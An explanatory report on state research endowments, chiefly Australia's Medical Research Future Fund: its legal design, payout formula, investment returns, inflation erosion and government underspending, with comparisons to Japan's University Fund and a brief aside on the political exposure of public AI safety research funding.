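# State Research Endowments: Australia's Medical Research Future Fund, Japan's University Fund and the Design of a Public AI Safety Trust

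## What is a state research endowment, and why would a government create one?

A state research endowment is a pool of capital that a government sets aside and invests so that the returns, not the capital, pay for research. Universities and private foundations have long worked this way. Governments mostly pay for research from each year's taxes and borrowing, through a budget that parliament approves. Since 2015, Australia and Japan have both created large endowments, Australia for medical research and Japan for its research universities.

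Australia's parliament created the Medical Research Future Fund (MRFF) in August 2015. The government paid in A$20 billion in seven instalments, the last in July 2020, and took most of the money from savings in the health budget. The fund pays for medical research and for turning the results into treatments. The independent Future Fund Board invests the capital alongside several other government funds. The MRFF was worth A$25.4 billion in March 2026, according to the Australian Department of Health's *About the MRFF*. It had supported 1,766 grants by the end of 2025, according to the department's *10 years of the Medical Research Future Fund*.

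Japan's University Fund is younger and several times larger. The cabinet decided on it in December 2020, and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a government body that funds research, began investing in March 2022. The government allocated ¥10 trillion, about nine-tenths of it as loans. JST's *FY2025 Annual Report* gives total assets of ¥12.25 trillion at the end of March 2026, or roughly US$77 billion at that month's exchange rate. The returns support doctoral students and a small group of universities that the education minister certifies, up to a limit of ¥300 billion a year in real terms. JST explains the fund by comparing Harvard's endowment, which was ¥4.5 trillion, with the University of Tokyo's, which was ¥19 billion.

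Australia's accounts for the financial year 2023–24 show how capital becomes a grant. According to the Australian Department of Finance, the fund began the year with A$21.9 billion. The Future Fund Board invested it under an investment mandate, a written direction from the treasurer and the finance minister that sets the target return and risk. The ministers may not use the mandate to make the Board buy a particular asset or back a particular company. The investments earned A$1.81 billion after fees that year. Months before the year began, the Board had set a distribution ceiling, the most the fund could pay out, of A$870 million, and the government settled on A$650 million. The health minister's officials had that sum moved in quarterly instalments into a health department account, from which the department paid grants under written agreements with the recipients. With the earnings added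 and the A$650 million paid out, the fund held A$23.1 billion in June 2024.

In 2021–22, however, the Medical Research Future Fund returned 0.1 per cent and still paid out A$455 million, so its balance fell. An endowment funds its spending from returns over many years, and any capital it spends in a bad year must be replaced from later returns.

Governments also run investment funds that are not endowments. The Australian Department of Finance's *Investment Fund Principles* cover any purchase of financial assets to pay for a policy, whether the money comes from earnings or capital. Australia's DisabilityCare fund, for example, is a spend-down fund because it pays out A$4 billion a year until nothing remains. A fund's name may not show whether it is an endowment. The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), Australia's older medical research funder, pays its grants from the Medical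 Research Endowment Account, which has no invested capital.

### Appropriations and special accounts

In Australia, all money the national government raises goes into a single Consolidated Revenue Fund, and none can be withdrawn unless a law authorises it. The usual authority is an annual appropriation, by which parliament approves spending for one year. The Australian Department of Finance's *Guide to Appropriations (RMG 100)* describes this yearly process as parliament's regular chance to scrutinise what the government does. A research programme funded by annual appropriations goes through that scrutiny every year.

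A special account is a legal ledger within the Consolidated Revenue Fund that sets money aside for a listed purpose without investing it in financial assets. According to guidance from the Australian Department of Finance, a special account is not a bank account. Its balance is the amount that the government is permitted to spend on the purpose, which credits raise and debits lower. An account that parliament creates by statute lasts until parliament repeals the statute, whereas the authority in an annual appropriation ends after three years. But a department still needs the government's agreement before it spends more than its approved estimate for the year, even if the account has a large balance. The MRFF also contains two special accounts, but unlike the NHMRC's arrangement, it has A$25 billion of investments attached to them.

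Australia's Department of Finance treats an investment fund as an exception that must be justified. Its principles cover whether there is a clear need to earmark money outside the normal budget, whether a special account would do instead, and who could manage the investments most efficiently. The department and the Department of the Treasury applied these tests to the MRFF in their *Statutory Review of the Medical Research Future Fund Act 2015* (2024), and compared the fund with the two ordinary methods.

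| | Endowment | Special account | Annual appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty for researchers | Has its own capital and a basis in law, but returns vary from year to year, and grants cannot keep pace with inflation unless the fund shrinks | Has a basis in law but no capital; grants can rise with inflation | Offers less certainty about future money; grants can rise with inflation |
| Flexibility for government | Extra administrative steps and less freedom in running grants | Few extra steps and more freedom over the timing of payments | No extra steps |
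| Cost | Needs capital up front, which raises gross debt and interest; investing carries costs and risk; net returns add money for grants | Avoids the cost of running a fund; the MRFF's capital could repay debt, but the government's net worth would fall over time | Same as for a special account |

Even the endowment's advantage in certainty is only partial. In 2021–22 and 2022–23, the distribution ceiling was below what the government had promised researchers. The government covered the shortfalls of A$172.5 million and A$52 million through the ordinary budget process, which the fund was supposed to make unnecessary.

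The two departments write in the review that, under either of the ordinary funding methods, uncommitted money would return to consolidated revenue at the end of each year unless the government approved otherwise. That is harsher than the finance department's guide warrants, since the guide states that unspent annual appropriations do not lapse at the end of the year. Both are probably right, because the legal authority to spend the money survives but a department needs fresh agreement in the budget to use it later, so the authority alone may not much help a laboratory waiting on a delayed payment.

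The departments count the loss of flexibility as a drawback, because a statutory fund makes the programme harder for a government to reform. A supporter of endowments would count this as the main benefit. The comparison cannot settle their disagreement about how far today's government should be able to bind the next one. The departments that wrote the comparison also manage the budget, so they are likely to value flexibility. Still, none of their five recommendations would close the fund.

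### The case for a fund set up in law

In the preamble to the *Medical Research Future Fund Act 2015*, Australia's parliament reasoned that medical research needs large sums over a long time, and judged that the best source was "a perpetual fund capable of generating income over the long term".

An Australian parliament lasts three years at most. Completing a doctorate, working in a junior post and then building a research group takes a decade or more, and a trial that follows patients for years can outlast several health ministers. If the money depends on a yearly vote, each stage carries a risk unrelated to the science, and some able people will go elsewhere. The 2024 review accepts that a legislated stream of income can help attract and keep good researchers.

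A statute also makes an endowment harder to end than a programme funded annually. Parliament has to keep renewing annual funding, so a government that has lost interest in a programme can simply ask for less. An endowment's legal framework stays in place unless parliament votes to change it, so a government that wants to dismantle the fund has to introduce a bill, defend it in public and get it through the Senate, where Australian governments seldom hold a majority.

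For example, a government bill of August 2021 would have taken the power to set the distribution ceiling away from the Future Fund Board and fixed the ceiling at A$650 million a year, which the government could then vary by ministerial order. The bill lapsed on 11 April 2022, when parliament dissolved for an election, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Proposed changes to the Medical Research Future Fund Act 2015* (2022). The Board kept its power and has since set a ceiling of A$1.1 billion for 2026–27. This is evidence of inertia more than of resistance, since parliament never rejected the bill. The same inertia may have held up an improvement, because the department argued that a fixed sum would let researchers plan ahead.

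The fund's own origin is better evidence about the promise, and it is less encouraging. Its first A$1 billion came from the Health and Hospitals Fund, another investment fund, which parliament created by statute in 2008 and abolished in 2015. The 2024 review also lists closing the MRFF and using the balance to reduce debt as an available option, which would require only an Act of parliament. The need for legislation slows down a government that lacks the votes or would rather avoid the argument, but a government with the votes and the will could still close the fund.

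Public research on AI safety, meaning work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, raises the same question because its budgets depend on the government of the day. Its institutions have already changed with governments. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 under a new government, and its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name the same year, after a change of president. Researchers deciding whether to spend ten years on the subject have to guess what the next government will want from it.

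### Capital, payout and recipients

People who call such a fund "protected" can mean different things. The law may protect the capital, so that a government cannot easily spend or divert it; the yearly payout, so that researchers can count on a certain sum; or the choice of recipients, so that a minister's preferences do not decide who gets a grant. An endowment can have any one of these protections without the others, and the Australian fund is close to an example of this.

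The capital is the best-protected part of the Medical Research Future Fund. The Future Fund Board invests it at arm's length from ministers, and when the Board sets the spending ceiling, it must take into account the principle of preserving the nominal value of the government's contributions over the long term. But because the principle covers only nominal value, A$20 billion would count as preserved after decades of inflation, however little it then bought. The 2015 Act also states that ministers need not top up the fund if it loses money.

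The payout is much less protected. The Act allows distributions up to a ceiling but sets no minimum, so the government decides in its budget how much researchers receive. In *Delivering world class health and medical research for Australia*, the health minister, Mark Butler, announced an extra A$508.5 million over four years, which would bring grants to A$1 billion a year by 2030–31. The Board had already permitted more than A$1 billion for 2025–26.

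The Act gives the choice of recipients the least protection. An expert body, the Australian Medical Research Advisory Board, sets a strategy and a list of priorities, and the health minister must take the priorities into account. The minister may also seek expert advice on the merits of a grant, but doesn't have to, and may consider any other relevant matter. The Act bars the Advisory Board's strategy from requiring money for a particular person or project, but the same provisions don't stop the minister from choosing particular recipients.

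A government can protect recipients without an endowment. The NHMRC has no invested capital, yet it awards its money through competitive schemes in which researchers propose their own projects. Japan divides responsibilities differently: outside financial experts monitor how JST invests, a government meeting sets the total for grants each year, and the education minister certifies which universities may receive the largest grants.

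Each protection therefore has to be assessed on separate evidence. A fund's accounts can show whether the capital has kept its value, budget papers can show whether the payout has been steady, and the records of individual grants can show whether ministers have steered money to favoured recipients.

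## How does Australia's fund turn capital into a sum it may spend?

Australia's treasurer and finance minister built up the Medical Research Future Fund's capital through a series of credits made by written order. The first, on 28 August 2015, was A$1.01 billion, and the next four were between A$1.3 billion and A$2.3 billion each. More than half of the A$20 billion total arrived in the two credits that followed, A$7.8 billion in July 2019 and A$3.2 billion in July 2020, according to the Australian Department of Finance. The early payouts were therefore small, with a first ceiling of A$69 million for 2015–16.

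The government's only investment mandate, issued in November 2015, still applies. It sets the Future Fund Board a target for average returns, after investment fees, of at least the cash rate plus 1.5 to 2 percentage points over a rolling ten years. The cash rate is the interest rate on overnight loans between banks, and the Reserve Bank of Australia, the country's central bank, sets a target for it. The mandate also limits the Board to an "acceptable but not excessive" level of risk, measured partly by the chance of a loss in a single year.

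Ministers may not pick the fund's investments, but they may set its benchmark return after consulting the Board. The Board's formula for the ceiling on grants includes that benchmark. If ministers raised it by one percentage point, which no government has done, the formula would allow another A$200 million a year in grants without any change to the Board's legal independence.

### From the investments to a grant

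The finance department keeps the first of the fund's two special accounts. The health department keeps the second, which can receive money only from the first.

By the first Friday in November, the Board has to give the finance minister its ceiling for the financial year that starts the following July. The government then decides in the budget how much of that to spend. Before each quarter, the health department estimates what it will owe to grant holders, and its senior officials request that amount under a power the health minister has delegated to them. The Act then requires the finance minister to direct the transfer. The Board must make sure that the first account holds enough money to cover it, which can mean selling investments.

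The health department can then pay the universities, medical research institutes, companies and government bodies that hold grants. The NHMRC and the government's Business Grants Hub run the applications.

The Act also allows payments from the fund to state and territory governments and directly to certain government-owned bodies. Neither type of payment had been made by the time of the 2024 review by the Australian Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury. The review recommended that parliament clarify that the health department may hold money in its account for short periods so that it can pay grants in instalments. Quarterly transfers keep these periods short, and money still in the fund continues to earn a return.

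### The formula for the ceiling

The Act leaves the method for setting the ceiling to the Board. Besides the principle of preserving nominal value, the Board must weigh a second one, that payouts shouldn't swing too much from year to year. It has turned the two into a sum with three terms:

*Amount for grants = A$20 billion × (cash rate + 1.75%) + one tenth of (fund balance − A$20 billion) + discretionary adjustment*

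The first term is what A$20 billion would earn in a year at the midpoint of the benchmark. The second adds a tenth of any surplus over the government's contributions, or subtracts a tenth of any shortfall. The third adjusts for anything the Board thinks the first two miss, such as abnormal markets, and can be zero.

The Board describes its two principles as "naturally competing objectives", and paying out a tenth of the surplus each year is its compromise between them. Paying out the whole surplus every year would keep the balance close to A$20 billion, but grants would rise and fall sharply with the markets. Ignoring the surplus would make grants steadier, but the balance could drift far from A$20 billion.

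Three of the Board's determinations show how the formula works at very different interest rates. The figures come from the Future Fund's *Maximum annual distribution for financial year 2021-22* (2020), the equivalent document for 2022–23, and *Maximum annual distribution for financial year 2024-25* (2023).

| A$ million, unless marked | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the figures used | 30 September 2020 | 31 December 2021 | 30 September 2023 |
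| Cash rate | 0.25% | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| A$20 billion × (cash rate + 1.75%) | 400 | 370 | 1,170 |
| One tenth of the surplus | 55 | 228 | 197 |
| Discretionary adjustment | 0 | 0 | −394 |
| **Available for grants** | **455** | **598** | **973** |
| Allowance for expenses | 94 | 99 | 168 |
| Legal limit on withdrawals | 549 | 697 | 1,141 |

The legal limit covers everything that leaves the first special account, including the Board's investment expenses. In its determinations, the Board therefore works out the sum for grants from the three terms, then adds its expenses to set the limit. The 2024 review instead describes the sum for grants as the three terms "less" the cost of managing the fund. The departments quote the sum for grants, before expenses are added, as the ceiling.

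In 2021–22, with the cash rate at 0.25 per cent, the benchmark midpoint was 2 per cent, or A$400 million on A$20 billion. The fund was worth A$553 million more than its contributions, and adding a tenth of that brought the total to A$455 million. The Board made no adjustment.

For 2024–25, the first term alone came to A$1,170 million, well above the A$973 million the Board eventually allowed. Adding the surplus term brought the formula's result to A$1,367 million, 57 per cent more than the previous year's ceiling of A$870 million. The Board then subtracted A$394 million, exactly twice the surplus term. It cited the uncertain market outlook, the large rise in the first term over the previous twelve months, the size of recent ceilings, and its duties to preserve the capital and smooth the payouts.

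Those are sensible reasons for a cut, but none of them leads to the figure of A$394 million. Subtracting twice the surplus term reverses its sign, so the Board in effect treated a fund almost A$2 billion above its contributions as though it were almost A$2 billion below them. The ceiling still rose by 12 per cent. The Board probably thought a rise of more than half was too much for one year and looked for a tidy way to reduce it.

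The Board seems to have kept making this adjustment. The fund held A$23.3 billion on 30 September 2024, when the cash rate was 4.35 per cent. If the Board again used that date, the first two terms for 2025–26 came to about A$1,550 million, but it set a ceiling of A$1,055 million. The same estimate for 2026–27, with a cash rate of 3.6 per cent, gives at least A$1,500 million, compared with a ceiling of A$1,100 million. Both results imply cuts of A$400 million or more. The adjustment, which the Board introduced for unusual conditions, has therefore probably become a regular part of the calculation. The ceiling has risen by 12, 8 and 4 per cent in successive years, much more smoothly than it would have under the formula alone.

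### Why the ceiling and the earnings move apart

The first term depends on the cash rate on a single day, not on what the fund earned. The Reserve Bank sets that rate to control inflation and support employment. A one-point rise in the cash rate adds A$200 million to the formula's result. If the fund instead earns one point more than expected on a balance of A$22 billion, it gains A$220 million, but only a tenth of that, A$22 million, is added to the next ceiling. The formula is therefore about nine times as sensitive to the central bank's decisions as to the Board's investment results.

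| Financial year | Return (%) | Benchmark (%) | Ceiling for grants (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 69 |
| 2016–17 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 118 |
| 2017–18 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 155 |
| 2018–19 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 243 |
| 2019–20 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 396 |
| 2020–21 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 579 |
| 2021–22 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 455 |
| 2022–23 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 598 |
| 2023–24 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 870 |
| 2024–25 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 973 |

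In 2020–21, its best year so far, the fund earned almost A$2.2 billion. That year the Board, following its formula, cut the next ceiling from A$579 million to A$455 million. By December 2021 the fund was A$2.28 billion above its contributions, but the cash rate had fallen to 0.1 per cent, so the formula's first term fell again, from A$400 million to A$370 million. The ceiling for 2022–23 rose only because a tenth of the much larger surplus more than offset that fall.

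Then interest rates rose. Between December 2021 and September 2023, the amount available to researchers under the first two terms of the formula more than doubled, from A$598 million to A$1,367 million, even though the fund's surplus shrank from A$2.28 billion to A$1.97 billion.

When a central bank cuts interest rates, shares, bonds and property tend to gain value, and when it raises rates they tend to lose it, so a payout tied to the cash rate will often be lowest just after the fund has made its largest gains. The payout limit also lags behind interest rates. The Board took its figures for 2024–25 from September 2023, so a grant payment in June 2025 came under a limit that reflected interest rates 21 months earlier.

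Linking the payout to the cash rate makes some sense, because a cautious investor's returns follow short-term interest rates over long periods, and a fund that must keep its capital shouldn't promise 5 per cent a year when safe assets pay almost nothing. But the mandate sets a target for the average return over ten years, while the formula bases each year's payout on the cash rate on a single day. Averaging the cash rate over several years would fit the mandate better and leave the Board less to correct by hand.

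The 2024 review accepts that the ceiling can differ from what the fund is able to pay. Its remedy, similar to that of the lapsed 2021 bill, is to set a fixed sum in the Act, which ministers could change after consulting the Board. This would end the swings, but it would also replace the Board's decision with a political one. That is a serious drawback when a better formula could mostly solve the problem.

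### How the investments have performed

The fund returned 5.3 per cent a year from September 2015 to December 2025, against a benchmark of 3.5 per cent under its mandate. In the year to December 2025 it returned 8.9 per cent, against a benchmark of 5.4 per cent. By then it had earned A$9.1 billion after fees and paid out A$3.8 billion. *Future Fund delivers annual return of 11.7%* (Goh, 2026), which also covers the Board's other funds, gives the latest result, a return of 8.7 per cent for the year to March 2026. In the ten full or part years to June 2025, the fund beat its benchmark six times, matched it once and fell short three times.

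The benchmark was easy to beat, though. The yearly figures appear to use the bottom of the mandate's range, the cash rate plus 1.5 percentage points, while the ceiling uses the midpoint. In 2021–22, for example, the benchmark was 1.6 per cent, and the cash rate was 0.1 per cent for most of the year. An average since 2015 also gives a year in which the fund held A$3 billion the same weight as one in which it held A$24 billion.

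Most of the Board's other funds have to beat inflation. The mandates for its drought, disaster and housing funds set a target of inflation plus 2 to 3 points. The medical fund returned 5.1 per cent a year over roughly the ten years to June 2025, which would have met the lower end of that target. This estimate relies on the target for the larger Future Fund, a separate A$290 billion fund that the Board runs to strengthen the national government's finances. The Future Fund's target is now inflation plus 4 to 5 points and was half a point higher until 2017. The Department of Finance's *Investment Funds* gives that target as 6.9 per cent a year over the ten years to June 2025, which implies inflation of about 2.8 per cent. Adding 2 to 3 points gives a target of roughly 4.8 to 5.8 per cent a year.

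The Board could probably have earned more with a different mandate, since the Future Fund itself returned 8 per cent a year over the decade. The Board had to be careful partly because the payout rule requires it to preserve the contributions and smooth the yearly payout, which gives it reason to avoid assets that may lose a lot of value in a bad year or take a long time to sell. According to the 2024 review, without the preservation principle the Board could hold more long-term investments with higher expected returns, and ministers could then raise the benchmark. Researchers might eventually get more money, but the fund would also fall further in a crash.

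### What it means to preserve nominal value

The Act's principle protects the fund's nominal value, not its purchasing power, which inflation has already reduced considerably since the last credit. Australian consumer prices rose by 3.8 per cent in the year to June 2021, and by 6.1, 6.0 and 3.8 per cent in the next three years. For the two most recent years, subtracting 4 percentage points from the Future Fund's one-year targets gives a fair estimate of inflation. The target was 6.1 per cent in 2024–25, which implies inflation of 2.1 per cent. It was 8 per cent in 2025–26, according to Michael West Media's *Future Fund head exits on top with 14.8 per cent return* (2026), which implies about 4 per cent.

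Together these increases come to about 29 per cent over six years. In June 2026, A$20 billion bought what A$15.5 billion had bought in June 2020, a loss of 22 per cent. Starting from June 2020 slightly exaggerates the loss, because the government made childcare free for about three months in mid-2020 and the price index dipped. Measured from March 2020, the loss is about 21 per cent. The original A$20 billion would have had to grow to A$25.7 billion to keep its June 2020 purchasing power.

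The fund has nearly kept its real value. It held about A$20.4 billion just after the last credit, or about A$26 billion in 2026 prices, and its balance in March 2026 was A$25.4 billion. This happened because returns were above the benchmark, the Board cut its own formula, and governments withdrew less than the ceiling allowed, not because of the payout rule.

If the fund earned exactly its benchmark midpoint, the Board made no adjustment and the government spent the full ceiling every year, the formula would slowly bring the balance back down towards A$20 billion. Let *S* be the surplus above A$20 billion and *r* the return. Each year the fund earns *r* on the whole balance and pays out a tenth of *S* as well as *r* on the A$20 billion, which leaves a surplus of *S* × (0.9 + *r*). With *r* at 5.85 per cent, as in the calculation for 2024–25, the surplus shrinks by about 4 per cent a year.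 With inflation at 2.5 per cent, the middle of the Reserve Bank's target range, A$20 billion would lose half its purchasing power in 28 years.

A rule that preserved the fund's real value, or purchasing power, would hold back enough of each year's return to cover inflation. At a return of 5.85 per cent and inflation of 2.5 per cent, it would allow a payout of 3.35 per cent, or A$670 million on A$20 billion. The first term of the Board's formula gave A$1,170 million. Under the nominal principle, the government can spend the extra A$500 million, which the fund would need to reinvest to maintain its purchasing power.

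The real rule would also have drawbacks. The benchmark return in the 2021–22 calculation was 2 per cent, below the Reserve Bank's inflation target. A strict real rule using the same expected return would have allowed no grants from that year's income, in the middle of a pandemic. Nominal preservation gives today's researchers more and later ones less, which some people will think fair if earlier medical discoveries do more good. It is harder to reconcile with the "perpetual fund" that parliament described in the preamble to the Act (Office of Parliamentary Counsel text), because a fund can keep its nominal value for ever while the research it supports dwindles.

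The same distinction applies to the 2024 review's most optimistic number. The two departments projected that the fund would exceed A$30 billion by 2033–34 if it met its benchmark and paid out A$650 million a year, and they argued from this that it could afford to spend more. But if inflation is 2.5 per cent from 2026 onwards, the original A$20 billion would need to grow to about A$31 billion by June 2034 to keep its 2020 purchasing power.

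## Why has Australia's fund spent less than it was allowed to?

The Future Fund Board sets a ceiling on each year's spending, but the cabinet decides in the Budget how much of it to use. The health department can draw no more than the government has approved. In the three financial years from July 2023, the government approved A$650 million a year, while the Board's ceilings were A$870 million, A$973 million and A$1,055 million. In total, the government approved A$948 million less than the Board allowed.

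The table compares each ceiling with what the government committed to grants. The figures to 2024–25 are from the 2024 review by the Australian Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury. The later ceilings are from the Department of Finance, and the later commitments from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2026).

| A$ million | Ceiling for grants | Commitments | Ceiling minus commitments | Top-up from ordinary budget |
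|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 118 | 61 | 57 | – |
| 2017–18 | 155 | 143 | 12 | – |
| 2018–19 | 243 | 222 | 21 | – |
| 2019–20 | 396 | 393 | 3 | – |
| 2020–21 | 579 | 598 | −19 | – |
| 2021–22 | 455 | 627.5 | −172.5 | 172.5 |
| 2022–23 | 598 | 650 | −52 | 52 |
| 2023–24 | 870 | 650 | 220 | – |
| 2024–25 | 973 | 650 | 323 | – |
| 2025–26 | 1,055 | 650 | 405 | – |
| 2026–27 (estimate) | 1,100 | 650 | 450 | – |

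"Commitments" here means the health department's grant payments, which can differ from the amount it drew from the fund that year. In 2020–21, for example, it paid out A$598 million but drew A$573 million, so the fund stayed within its limit.

Over the seven years to June 2023, the government committed A$151 million more than the combined ceilings. The underspending began in July 2023, when higher interest rates raised the ceiling but the government left its figure unchanged. Funding had nearly tripled between 2018–19 and 2022–23 before it was frozen, although Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament who led the campaign for higher payouts, told The Point that it had been frozen at A$650 million since 2018–19.

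Campaigners also point to an older promise. According to The Point, the government that created the fund pledged A$1 billion a year once the capital reached A$20 billion, which happened in July 2020. But interest rates were then close to zero, and the ceiling on annual spending didn't pass A$1 billion until 2025–26. The fund could not lawfully have paid the promised sum for those five years, so the shortfall has been entirely the government's choice only since July 2025.

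### The 10-year plan

Before 2018–19, the health department aimed to spend less each year than the ceiling, which the Board announced about eight months before the financial year began. Officials had to get approval through the Budget in those months, and then had a year to design the calls for applications, choose the recipients and sign the agreements.

Since the first 10-year investment plan began in 2018–19, the government has first announced what it intends to spend over a decade, rather than starting from the ceiling. The ceiling now matters only when it is too low to cover the planned spending. The second plan followed in 2022–23. The third, the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Medical Research Future Fund 3rd 10-year Investment Plan 2024-25 to 2033-34* (2024), commits A$6.5 billion, or A$650 million a year, across 22 initiatives.

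None of the three plans is legally binding. The Budget estimates spending for about four years ahead, and the plans' amounts for later years are indicative. Any cabinet can change them in its next Budget without asking parliament to amend the fund's Act. The only legal cap is the one the Board sets, although campaigners often call the A$650 million a "cap".

Still, the plan protected researchers when the ceiling fell, even though it had no legal force. Without the top-up in 2021–22, grants would have dropped by almost a quarter in one year, from A$598 million to A$455 million. The government paid for the top-up from the ordinary budget, and the health department kept that money separate from the fund's account.

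After 2023 the same fixed amount kept payouts down. Research Professional News' *Medical institutes disappointed as Australian fund's 10-year plan retains A$650 million* reported that the third plan's unchanged forecasts disappointed lobbyists who had asked for an increase. Simpson (2026), an official in the health department's research office, described the same decision as a rise in a letter to the Australian Society for Medical Research, writing that the government had added A$200 million in the 2024–25 Budget to reach A$6.5 billion over ten years. The addition averages A$20 million a year, but grants had already reached A$650 million in 2022–23, so researchers would have noticed no difference.

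Prices rose by about 10 per cent between June 2023 and June 2026, so A$650 million in June 2026 bought what about A$590 million had bought three years earlier. If inflation then ran at 2.5 per cent a year, the plan's last payment of A$650 million, in 2033–34, would be worth about A$485 million in 2023 prices.

### Two proposals to put the payout in law

The conservative government's 2021 bill would have replaced the Board's ceiling with a maximum of A$650 million a year from 2022–23. The Australian Department of Health said the change would let the government be confident of meeting the 10-year plan and issue a new investment mandate with a higher target return, since the payout would no longer depend on the old mandate. According to Research Australia's *Response to the Medical Research Future Fund (MRFF) Research Missions Program Consultation*, the maximum would have stayed fixed for five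 years, after which the government would have checked whether the fund had earned enough to raise it.

Labor, then in opposition, objected. Times Higher Education's *Australian medical research being 'short-changed'* (2026) reports that Tim Ayres, now the science minister, called the plan "yet another broken promise" and insisted that the fund could pay A$1 billion. The ceiling at the time was A$455 million, so the bill would have raised it, at least at first.

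The bill would have fixed payouts at A$650 million a year from 2022–23 to 2026–27, but it lapsed before the 2022 election, which Labor won. Labor's government committed the same amount in each of the first four years, and its health department budgeted the same for the fifth. Payouts to researchers have therefore matched those in the bill. The main differences are that A$52 million of the 2022–23 money came from the ordinary budget and that the fund kept its cautious investment mandate.

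The 2024 review returned to the idea, but recommended setting the amount the fund would actually pay each year, whatever the markets did. The bill had set only a maximum, so a cabinet could still spend as little as it liked. The review suggested starting at A$650 million. The treasurer and finance minister could change the sum by legislative instrument, a rule that ministers make under an Act. They would have to review it at least every five years, though they would not have to change it, and they could set a schedule of different amounts for future years.

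The review's text describes the instrument as "disallowable", so either house of parliament could strike it down. A government that wanted to cut the payout would then need the Senate to let the cut stand, whereas now it needs only a Budget decision. The change would remove the Board's independent limit, but since 2023 the problem has been too little spending, and the Board cannot make a government spend more.

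The proposal's weakness is that its starting figure of A$650 million would keep losing value until ministers chose to act, because the review didn't recommend raising it with consumer prices. Under existing rules, the payout from Australia's A$500 million-a-year housing fund will rise with consumer prices from 2029–30. Parliament has not adopted the review's recommendation, and no bill to carry it out appears to have followed. The Board set the 2026–27 ceiling under the original rule.

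### What the fund could afford

In 2025 Ryan asked the Parliamentary Budget Office, an independent agency that estimates the cost of policies for members of parliament, what would happen if the government spent more. The office's *Alternative MRFF disbursements allocated to the ten year medical research plan* (2025) starts from an estimated balance of A$24.1 billion in June 2025 and assumes that the fund earns the return in its mandate and pays fees of 0.33 per cent of its balance. The last column below converts the office's results into June 2025 prices, assuming inflation of 2.5 per cent a year.

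| Yearly payout from 2025–26 | Balance in June 2036 (A$ billion) | The same in June 2025 prices (A$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| A$650 million | 35.4 | 27.0 |
| A$750 million | 33.9 | 25.8 |
| A$1 billion | 30.1 | 23.0 |
| A$1.4 billion ("break-even") | 24.1 | 18.4 |

Campaigners took up the break-even figure. *Australia can double medical research funding* (2025), from the Office of Monique Ryan, argues that the government could more than double its spending and still keep more in the fund than its founders intended. The Australian Society for Medical Research cited the same projections in its *Submission for the 2026-27 Federal Budget*, which asked for payouts that would keep the fund at or above A$20 billion.

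The arithmetic is right in nominal terms, but spending A$1.4 billion a year would reduce the fund's purchasing power by about 24 per cent in eleven years. It would also be unlawful under the present rules, because it is well above the ceilings of A$1,055 million and A$1,100 million. To spend that much, the government would have to persuade the Board to change its method or parliament to change the Act.

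The projections also assume higher returns than the fund has averaged so far. The Parliamentary Budget Office's yearly tables imply a return before fees that rises from about 5.7 per cent at the start to 6.7 per cent by 2035–36. The fund averaged 5.3 per cent from 2015 to December 2025. If it earned 5.3 per cent after all costs, the break-even payout would be nearer A$1.3 billion, and paying out A$1 billion a year would leave A$28 billion in 2036 instead of A$30.1 billion. The office calls its projections "highly uncertain". The fund is ahead of them so far, since the office expected A$24.7 billion in June 2026 and the Australian Department of Health reports A$25.4 billion in March 2026.

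The smaller request, for A$1 billion a year, which the country's leading research universities also made, is much easier to defend. On the office's assumptions, paying that much would reduce the fund's real value by only about 5 per cent. A level payout of roughly A$900 million a year would hold that value steady. At A$650 million, the fund would grow by 12 per cent after inflation, while the grants it pays for would shrink.

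### The May 2026 Budget

The Australian Government decided in May 2026 to increase the fund's payouts. According to its *Budget Paper No. 2*, it will add A$508.5 million over the four years from 2026–27 and raise payouts to A$1 billion a year from 2030–31.

Much of the rise comes late. The government has promised researchers an extra A$508.5 million over the first four years, but they would receive an extra A$700 million if payouts climbed to A$1 billion in equal steps. The budget measure gives no yearly amounts. If payouts rose from today's A$650 million by the same amount each year until 2029–30, they would reach about A$853 million that year, and more than half of the total rise would fall in the last two of the five years.

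The Association of Australian Medical Research Institutes expects even more of the increase to come at the end. It told The Point that the budget papers put the 2029–30 payout at around A$745 million, which would leave A$255 million of the A$350 million rise to a single year. But the A$745 million figure doesn't fit the announced total. If payouts rise every year and end only A$95 million above the present level, they can add at most A$380 million over the four years.

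The full A$1 billion is due after at least one more election and outside the four years that the Budget covers in detail. It also depends on the ceiling for 2030–31, which the Board hasn't set yet and doesn't have to until November 2029. In the meantime, the government will keep underspending. Even if the annual ceiling stayed at A$1,100 million, about A$1.3 billion would go unused between July 2026 and June 2030.

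The government first put the extra money in the Contingency Reserve, a part of the Budget for expected spending that it hasn't yet assigned to a department, to be held until it finished a national health and medical research strategy. That is why the health department's estimate for 2026–27 is still A$650 million. The government has since met this condition by publishing the strategy, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Strategy and funding for a thriving health and medical research sector*. Butler announced that about a quarter of the new money, A$128 million, will go towards the administrative costs of research, which the government supports unevenly across the organisations that win grants.

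On the Parliamentary Budget Office's assumptions, this path would leave about A$32 billion in the fund in June 2036. The fund would need A$31.6 billion to match its June 2025 purchasing power. The government may not have aimed for this, but by underpaying in the early years, its new plan would produce nearly the same result as a rule for preserving the fund's real value.

### The case for holding back

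Simpson's letter, written two months before the Budget, gives the official reasons for the A$650 million figure. The ceiling had varied widely, the government had covered two shortfalls, and the plan offered researchers stable funding despite market swings. The letter also lists the Board's duty to preserve the fund's capital.

In 2023, stability was a good reason to spend less than the ceiling. The government had just topped up the fund twice and had reason to doubt that a ceiling of A$870 million would last. Research grants run for several years, so if the government had spent up to one high ceiling, the next might not have covered its commitments. But every ceiling since has been higher, so spending a steady A$870 million a year from 2023–24 would have been lawful in all four years and just as easy to plan around.

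The risk of another shortfall has also fallen, partly because of the restraint. In March 2026 the fund was A$5.4 billion above the original A$20 billion, and a tenth of that surplus counts towards the ceiling. Even if the cash rate fell back to 0.1 per cent, as in 2021, the formula would permit more than A$700 million after the Board's expenses, unless the Board made a further cut. At that rate, the ceiling would drop below A$650 million only if the fund also lost part of its surplus.

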